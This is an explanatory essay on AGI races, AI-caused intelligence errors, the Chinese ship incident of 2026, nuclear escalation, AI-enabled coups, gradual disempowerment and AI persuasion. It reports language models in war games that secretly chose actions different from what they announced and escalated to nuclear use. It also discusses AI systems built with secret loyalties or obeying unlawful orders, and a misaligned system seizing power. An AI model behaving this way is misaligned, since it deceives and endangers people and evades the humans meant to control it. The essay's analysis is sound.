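RAND's prisoner's dilemma study models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both also lose *c*, the expected harm from dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

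Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x* but exposes it to the loss *c*. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

To see how the shared danger changes the game, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25. The left-hand side is then 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared loss *c* is 1 | Payoffs if *c* is 3 |
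|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 to the racer, 3 to the other | 5 to the racer, 1 to the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get a payoff of 5 when mutual restraint would have given them 6. When *c* is 3, mutual restraint is stable, because a country facing a careful rival does better by being careful too. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that slows down alone falls from 3 to 1.

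Trust therefore still matters when both countries know that racing is dangerous. Let *t* be the probability that the rival is being careful. With these numbers, accelerating always brings a gain of 2, but it adds the danger *c* only if the rival would otherwise have kept the world safe. Restraint is better when

$$t>2/c$$

If the shared loss is 3, a country does better to stay careful only when it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. If the loss is 10, that threshold falls to 20%. In the model, a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the shared loss by more than 2, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

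Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose American leaders estimate the shared loss at 1 and Chinese leaders estimate it at 3. The Americans accelerate whatever China does, and China's best response is to accelerate too, even though its leaders think the race is a mistake. Research that gave both governments the same evidence about loss of control might encourage restraint more than convincing only one of them would.

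RAND also considers a race that continues for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then agree to be careful and threaten to race permanently if either breaks the agreement. Suppose a round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both are careful, 0.5 to each if both race, and 1.5 to a country that races alone. Under RAND's condition with *c* equal to 1, the threat keeps both careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. Above 50%, the race is likely to end too soon for the punishment to deter them. Restraint could therefore hold for years and then fail as AGI gets close.

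Root reaches a gloomier result about repetition. In his one-round model, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding repeated rounds, AGI "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both sides. MAIM is meant to keep attacks rare by threatening them, whereas the countries in Root's model carry them out.

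### Checking that a rival is holding back

In every version of RAND's model, a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will. A negotiated agreement to hold back therefore needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. RAND cites nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals accepting limits because they feared a common danger. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

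Hendrycks and colleagues suggest verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Knowing the location and number of chips would not show whether they were serving customers or automating AI research. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself, which could expose military and commercial secrets, the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified. An AI inspector might help if both governments had tested it and it could report only whether a project had broken the rules. The governments would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with it and that it had seen every data centre.

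How well inspections work also depends on how long cheating takes. If each monthly inspection had an independent 50% chance of finding a secret project, a six-month project would go undetected less than 2% of the time, but a one-month project would go undetected half the time. Faster AI progress would therefore make the same inspections much less reliable, so an agreement would have to stop countries well short of being able to finish such a project quickly.

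Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept verification without pressure, and think the threat of sabotage could provide it. But the threat could also give a government a reason to hide its most important data centres from inspectors, because an attacker could use an inspector's map to choose targets. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would reduce the fear of sabotage, though a promise alone would run into the commitment problem.

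The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help with false alarms, because officials could ask about a strange cyberattack or a runaway system before responding. But it would not let either government check what was running in the other's data centres.

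## Could AI errors and faster decisions start an unintended war?

A government can start a war it doesn't want because it acts on a false report or because its rival misunderstands what it is doing. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, perhaps because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing a line its rival would fight over. The researchers know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have often raised tensions.

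AI errors and faster decisions could contribute to an unintended war. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that a rival is moving its missiles out of their garrisons. Commanders are used to getting answers in minutes and the system is usually right, so nobody checks the report against other evidence or looks for a mistake. The commanders put their own forces on alert as a precaution. The rival's sensors correctly detect the alert. Its leaders know they did nothing to provoke it, so they conclude that an attack is coming and move their missiles out of their garrisons, as the AI system had wrongly reported at the start.

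Independent checks normally stop this. If three people each catch nine in ten false reports, only one false report in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the last two trust what they receive, one in ten gets through. If AI also lets analysts write ten times as many reports, with the same share of errors, commanders will receive 1,000 times as many false ones as before.

In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers could check the warning against radars and satellites because those sensors did not depend on the faulty computer. The sensors showed no missiles.

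### The Chinese ship

A CNN article of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), described a recent failure of such checks. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating through the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

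Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind commanders are used to relying on. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the error.

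The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People are more likely to question a strange answer in a chat window than the same answer in an official format, which looks as if somebody has already checked it. American officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders acted on it.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the move to intercept the ship, but only two for the detail that armed personnel were preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. On 2 October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone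 AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the story as not independently verified.

CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also not public why officials took a second look. They may have caught the error in a routine review, which would mean the safeguards worked, though late, or they may have caught it by luck because someone happened to be curious.

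The step from boarding a ship to nuclear war is conjecture. Biddle (2026) claims in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the Chinese government to respond with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone, which no one has shown that existing arsenals could do. Two earlier incidents suggest that even the first step was far from certain. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China demanded an apology. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which the United States blamed on faulty targeting information. Both errors happened without AI, and neither led to fighting between the two countries. But the United States was not at war with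 Iran in 1993, and China's armed forces were much weaker in both years than they are now.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and miss problems it hasn't flagged. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) thinks the ship incident looks like a textbook example. That is plausible, but nobody outside the military knows how the analyst questioned the chatbot, so haste or poor training could also explain it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the evidence.

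Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, even though it made errors up to 10% of the time. Requiring human approval doesn't prevent such errors if the person approves every target.

More AI might also have prevented some errors. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data that was probably in the system used for the day's 1,000 strikes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who said human analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and suggests that AI could have spotted the school with an internet search. These accounts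 are compatible, because software can catch an old mistake in a target list only if it rechecks the list. Otherwise, it helps commanders act on the mistake sooner.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. People who want a human to check such warnings hope for someone like him. Petrov distrusted the computer partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer would find it harder to disagree with an AI system that had been right thousands of times and could fluently explain the small number.

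Someone could also cause a false warning deliberately. In a *Foreign Affairs* analysis that appears in Bulgarian on Dnes.bg as *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher worries that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It fooled few people for long, but a leader under attack might have only minutes to decide.

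### When the information is correct

Today's AI could lead to nuclear war even without false reports, according to Slovic and Lin (2026) in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that it could overload leaders with information and magnify ordinary weaknesses in human judgment. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official has to guess why. The launchers might be preparing to fire, or the country that owns them might be hiding them because it fears an attack.

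One weakness Slovic and Lin discuss is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. As evidence, they cite a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win with conventional weapons, or it could drop a nuclear weapon on a city and end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. Among respondents told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it, compared with 27.6% of a different group told it would kill 2 million.

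The researchers then showed people both nuclear options together. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for using either weapon rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. This result is the most relevant to AI, because a planning system that quickly listed many options, all accurately described, might make a nuclear strike more attractive just by including a worse one.

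The survey supports the claim that accurate numbers are not enough for good judgment, but its respondents were members of the public who faced no consequences and had no advisers. It is reasonable to infer that AI makes the problem worse, though the survey did not test AI. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses, which would be useful even if that inference is wrong.

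### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side forecast what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

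| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure may not be cautious in a crisis.

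The games also produced the kind of misreading that starts unintended wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced, and Gemini forecast on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would again stop short of nuclear weapons. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule then turned into all-out war.

That accident rule makes the last column of the table hard to interpret. The game randomly replaced some chosen actions with more aggressive ones, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, so only Gemini's single case was deliberate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis, and only once it had reached the nuclear levels. The rule is fair for testing how models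 respond to an accident, but it makes the games useless for estimating how often accidents would lead to war.

The high rates of tactical use are harder to dismiss, but they have limits too. Each model played 14 sides in the tournament, counting both sides of a game against itself, so 7% is one side in one game. The column for tactical use also includes higher levels, some of which were threats. Payne assigned the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, and some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. A model playing an aggressive leader in a game with a winner may behave quite differently from the same model advising a real president. The tournament had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The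 models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their behavior.

These experiments are therefore poor evidence about the probability of war, but better evidence against assuming that a language model will be cautious by default. A staff officer who asked one for options might never learn how much the wording of the question affected the answer.

### Automated launch and promises of human control

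No country is known to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", partly automated retaliation. If an attack had killed the Soviet leadership, the system could have passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, who would still have had to order the launch. Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders, because they no longer had to fire on an uncertain warning to be sure of retaliating.

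Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could use automation to coerce other states. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any country that came to its aid, NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Russia's leader could rule out a change of mind by giving the decision to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz presented this scenario to more than 100 serving British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, when the threat was automated, the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position.

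The effect is moderate, but it gives a government a reason to automate, or to pretend that it has. An automated threat would be more prone to error than Perimeter, because a retaliation system can wait for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the capital, whereas a coercive system has to recognise something as ambiguous as a NATO intervention. It might mistake an exercise or a rescue mission for an intervention, and no one could call off its response.

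Horowitz and colleagues think a government might automate its nuclear forces if it fears losing its ability to retaliate, or if it fears a coup and wants a few trusted people to be able to control those forces.

Some states have promised to keep humans in charge of using nuclear weapons. American policy since 2022 has required a human "in the loop" for every decision to use them, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision. Their statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state. Russia would be an important addition, but NUS Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* reports that until January 2025 Russia refused to discuss reducing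 nuclear risks unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

Even universal promises would be hard to check, since a launch system with a human operator can look the same from outside as one without. The promises would also cover only the final decision. In the ship incident, people were in charge throughout. A president could likewise keep every promise about human control and still order a nuclear strike because of a false report written by AI. Peter W. Singer, a scholar of modern warfare, seems to share this worry in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, though he predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

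### Would a superintelligence make the same mistakes?

A superintelligence should be much less likely to misread a cargo manifest. It could check the manifest against shipping records and satellite images in seconds, state its confidence and suggest innocent explanations. It might also foresee how an alert would look to the other side. The mistakes of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how often a superintelligence would be wrong, but better evidence of how people behave when a machine's answer seems right. Greater accuracy could make that behaviour worse.

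Suppose that a warning system raises a serious false alarm once every ten years, and that people catch 99% of these alarms. People would then miss one about every 1,000 years. If a superintelligence replaced the system and people stopped checking, it would be safer only if it raised a false alarm less than once every 1,000 years, which would make it more than 100 times as reliable as the old system.

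A superintelligence might be far more reliable than that, but this would be hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a system raises false alarms less than once in 1,000 years, its operators would have to watch it run for about 3,000 years without one. They could simulate those years, but the simulation would only be as good as their understanding of nuclear crises. Chatham House considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Nuclear crises are so rare that there may never be enough real data to establish how reliable a system would be in one.

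An enemy would also try to deceive the system. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that false data could make neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's models, misidentify things with high confidence. A superintelligence would be harder to fool, but a rival might use its own superintelligence to design the deception. Even a superintelligence could not discover a rival's decision about whether to attack if the rival's leaders had not yet made one.

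Speed could reduce or increase the risk of an unintended war. If leaders have 15 minutes to respond to a warning and the analysis takes ten, they have five minutes to think. A system that did the analysis in one minute would give them 14. Horowitz and colleagues also expect that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time. But if both sides connect their systems to weapons that act within seconds, each has to react before the other does, and people no longer take part in the decisions. Commanders would probably do this first with conventional weapons such as drones and missile defences. Political leaders could then find that a clash between these weapons had already started a war.

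Leaders could try to keep a check on a superintelligence by having a separately built system examine the same warning with different sensors, and by requiring a delay before anyone fired. Two systems trained on the same data might make the same mistake, so the second would need to be trained on different data. A country would accept the delay much more readily if its weapons would survive an attack.

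## How could superintelligence weaken political order within countries?

People's ability to refuse orders is a safeguard in domestic politics, as it is in a nuclear crisis. Rulers can't collect taxes, run courts or police the streets without the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, so they usually leave these people some rights and some of the country's wealth, and most people obey most of the time. Superintelligence could upset this equilibrium by doing the work that rulers now need people to do.

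Refusal to obey orders helped stop South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, after he declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done it, though Yoon disputed this. The lawmakers voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Refusal was not enough in Beijing in 1989, when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people or more.

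### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let one person or a small group seize power, because a coup would no longer need so many willing helpers. It might happen like this:

1. A government automates much of its army, police and civil service, perhaps because a rival is doing the same.
2. The new systems obey whoever holds the highest office, whether or not an order is legal.
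3. The leader cancels an election. Officers and officials object, but they no longer control anything the leader needs.
4. The systems identify people who are organising protests, and police robots detain them before a crowd can gather.

People other than a head of state could also try to seize power. Davidson and colleagues worry that a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that armed forces later use, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and weapons design.

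Suppose a coup needs *n* helpers and each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing or wrecking it. The probability that none of them does is 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.7% for 1,000 helpers but 78% for 50. Real helpers influence each other, and a coup can survive some refusals, but a plotter who needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

Whether military AI would make a coup easier depends largely on whose orders it obeys. Engineers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, and a leader could not bribe it or threaten its family. It might then be a stricter check on a leader than human soldiers are. But the government buying the systems would influence their rules, and a leader planning a coup would try to change them. The coup would also be risky for the plotters, because once they had removed the people who could restrain the AI, a misaligned system might easily take power from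 them.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and the nearest evidence concerns surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised, and that advanced democracies were using it too. AI surveillance helps a government find its opponents, but the government still needs people to arrest them for now.

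### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose influence over the state without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. If AI did the work better, competition would push companies and governments to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result.

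Workers could lose much of the influence that strikes give them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. If half of all workers went on strike and output fell in proportion to their pay, the country would lose 30% of its income. If AI had reduced the share paid to workers to 2%, the same strike would reduce income by only 1%.

Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by these taxes to today's "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Such governments need less from their citizens, so they can ignore them and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would prevent poverty, but it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

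People could be richer than today while having less and less say in what the economy produced or which laws governed them. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this scenario to patterns in how people use chatbots. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, humans could start to lose influence while they still hold the jobs.

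Political institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one. Many governments also spend heavily on pensioners because they vote, even though they do little paid work and cannot be soldiers. But Norway's oil only reduced the state's need for its citizens' taxes. It still needs human judges, soldiers and workers, and there is no precedent for a state that hardly needs its citizens at all.

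### How far does AI persuasion reach?

Refusing an order alone is dangerous, so people usually refuse only when they expect others to join them. A ruler could therefore also weaken this check by changing what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

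| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive person in each expert group won £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

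The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making false claims.

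The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

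These results transfer only partly to elections. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it costs little. The participants were also paid for their attention, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Campaigns struggle to get that much of a voter's time. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. They could no longer detect the humans' effect, or any effect on a new donation.

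Suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and that each point of attitude change moved votes by one percentage point, which is probably generous. The average shift across all voters would be about 0.6 points the next day and 0.1 points months later. That could decide a very close election, but the other side could use AI too. The calculation would change if people had such conversations every day with an assistant they trusted. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repetition would sustain the effect. They note that the company behind a popular model could gain influence by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

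Mass protest depends on what people believe others think. Someone who hates the government may stay at home because they think everyone else is content. A ruler could encourage that impression with thousands of fake citizens online, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe the "liar's dividend", which means that once people know convincing fakes exist, an official can dismiss a genuine recording of a crime as fake. The experiments did not test whether AI can discourage protest in these ways, or whether it could persuade soldiers to accept a coup. AI could also help protesters find one another and show how many they are.

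### From disorder to existential catastrophe

Countries have recovered from riots, coups and civil wars, so political disorder is a risk factor rather than an existential catastrophe in itself.

A struggle for power in a nuclear state could leave it unclear who controls the weapons. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home for three days and cut the communications he would have needed to authorise a nuclear launch. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon, but a foreign government watching such a struggle might fear a launch.

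Disorder could also make a pandemic deadlier. Quarantines and vaccination campaigns depend on people believing what officials tell them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about COVID-19 that spread on social media. Even good countermeasures would save fewer people if many refused them.

Leaders in trouble at home might start a war to win back support. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, days after large protests. They also had other motives, and political scientists disagree about how often leaders start wars as a distraction.

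Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew many such links as a causal map. Its arrows run from present-day AI, through its effects on information, cybersecurity, and relations between states, companies and citizens, to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AGI. The map shows possible routes without estimating how likely they are, and even a real route may add little to the total risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately left out most of AI's benefits.

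In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her imagined 2040, manipulation, surveillance, hacking and mass unemployment have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust their governments enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

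The accumulative hypothesis depends on damage outpacing repair. Suppose disruptions destroy 3% of a society's ability to cope each year. If repairs restore only 2%, about 60% of the original ability remains after 50 years, but if they restore the full 3%, none is lost. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that speeds the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their accounts, societies slide towards disaster without much opposition, whereas real people organise, strike and change the law.

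Jedlička's objection makes a quiet decline less likely, but he expects that resistance could bring major conflict, possibly before superintelligence exists. People could cause an upheaval because they expect AI to take their livelihoods, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic supports the idea that a crisis can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. She accepts that researchers still need to test the accumulative hypothesis with simulations and historical data.

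The links in these accounts have very different levels of support:

| Link | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI can change people's opinions | Large randomised experiments | Most of the effect fades within months |
| AI helps governments watch their citizens | Many governments already use it | Most of the people who act on the information are still human |
| Social media algorithms polarise voters and paralyse governments | Online groups and disinformation campaigns that exploited these algorithms | In experiments during the 2020 American election, switching users to a chronological feed did not measurably reduce polarisation |
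| States that need their citizens less also serve them less | The record of some oil-rich states | Exceptions such as Norway |
| Power struggles endanger control of nuclear weapons | Incidents such as the 1991 Soviet coup attempt | None has led to a nuclear strike |
| Small disruptions add up to permanent global collapse | Thought experiments and comparisons with other complex systems | No historical example |

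The evidence is strongest for the early steps and weakest for the last step, to existential catastrophe. That last step usually requires a nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than any in history. The main exception is a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

### When would a tyranny be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Past tyrannies never permanently disempowered their subjects in this sense, because rulers died and their heirs quarrelled, guards turned on their rulers, subjects rebelled, or foreign armies defeated the regime.

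AI might remove each of these ways out. Automated guards would not try to take power for themselves, and surveillance could detect a rebellion early enough to stop it. A ruler could instruct the AI systems to keep enforcing his policies after his death, or to choose a loyal successor.

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the annual chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even that regime wouldn't be permanent, and nobody knows whether any political system could keep the chance so low as technology and the economy changed.

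The regime would also have to cover the world, or at least leave no free country able to challenge it. A dictatorship in one country would be terrible for its people, but other countries could still compete with it and offer refuge. Lasting tyranny becomes an existential danger mainly if a dictatorship controls a country with a decisive strategic advantage, or if governments everywhere adopt the same methods of control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say AI surveillance almost certainly raises the possibility of such a regime, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

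### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

If AI could do nearly everything, it would remove the bargaining power that helped workers win the vote. Political institutions survived industrialisation, which destroyed many trades and crowded workers into miserable cities, and over the following century many countries gave those workers the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines made workers more productive or replaced them only at narrow tasks, so factories and armies still needed people. AI could end that need within a few years, before voters and courts had time to respond.

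Power might spread instead of concentrating. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with rich opponents. If many groups had equally capable AI, no single group could easily use it to dominate the rest. But wide access would also help people who want to build weapons.

Shared access to AI could help citizens keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with fast-moving negotiations. Such systems could also read every new law or trace where public money goes. In South Korea, better information would have helped lawmakers reach the chamber in time to vote, but it would not have helped much against an automated army that took orders only from the president.

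The rules for commanding automated forces therefore matter more than how well informed citizens are. A country could require several officials from different branches of government to approve any use of those forces at home, and let independent inspectors check them for hidden loyalties. Parliaments would find it easiest to pass such rules while the armed forces still need human soldiers, because a leader who ignored the rules would have to persuade those soldiers to go along.

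## Could superintelligence lower the other risks instead?

The world already has nuclear arsenals and laboratories that can alter viruses, and superintelligence might make both less dangerous. For this reason, Nick Bostrom has long argued that it matters which technologies arrive first. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. A superintelligence designed to help humanity could then reduce other dangers, such as war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

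Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20% risk and superintelligence a 10% risk. Facing nanotechnology first and superintelligence afterwards gives a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Facing superintelligence first gives a total risk of 10%, if it then removes the danger from nanotechnology. But building superintelligence earlier might leave less time to make it safe. If that raised the risk from superintelligence above 28%, facing it first would make the total risk higher.

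People could also develop superintelligence before nanotechnology by slowing nanotechnology down, without speeding up AI. In 2003 Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". By 2014 he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad, because it would bring superintelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his book, a major reason for this view was that he judged the dangers of waiting to be low compared with the danger from AI itself.

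### The risk of waiting and the risk of arriving

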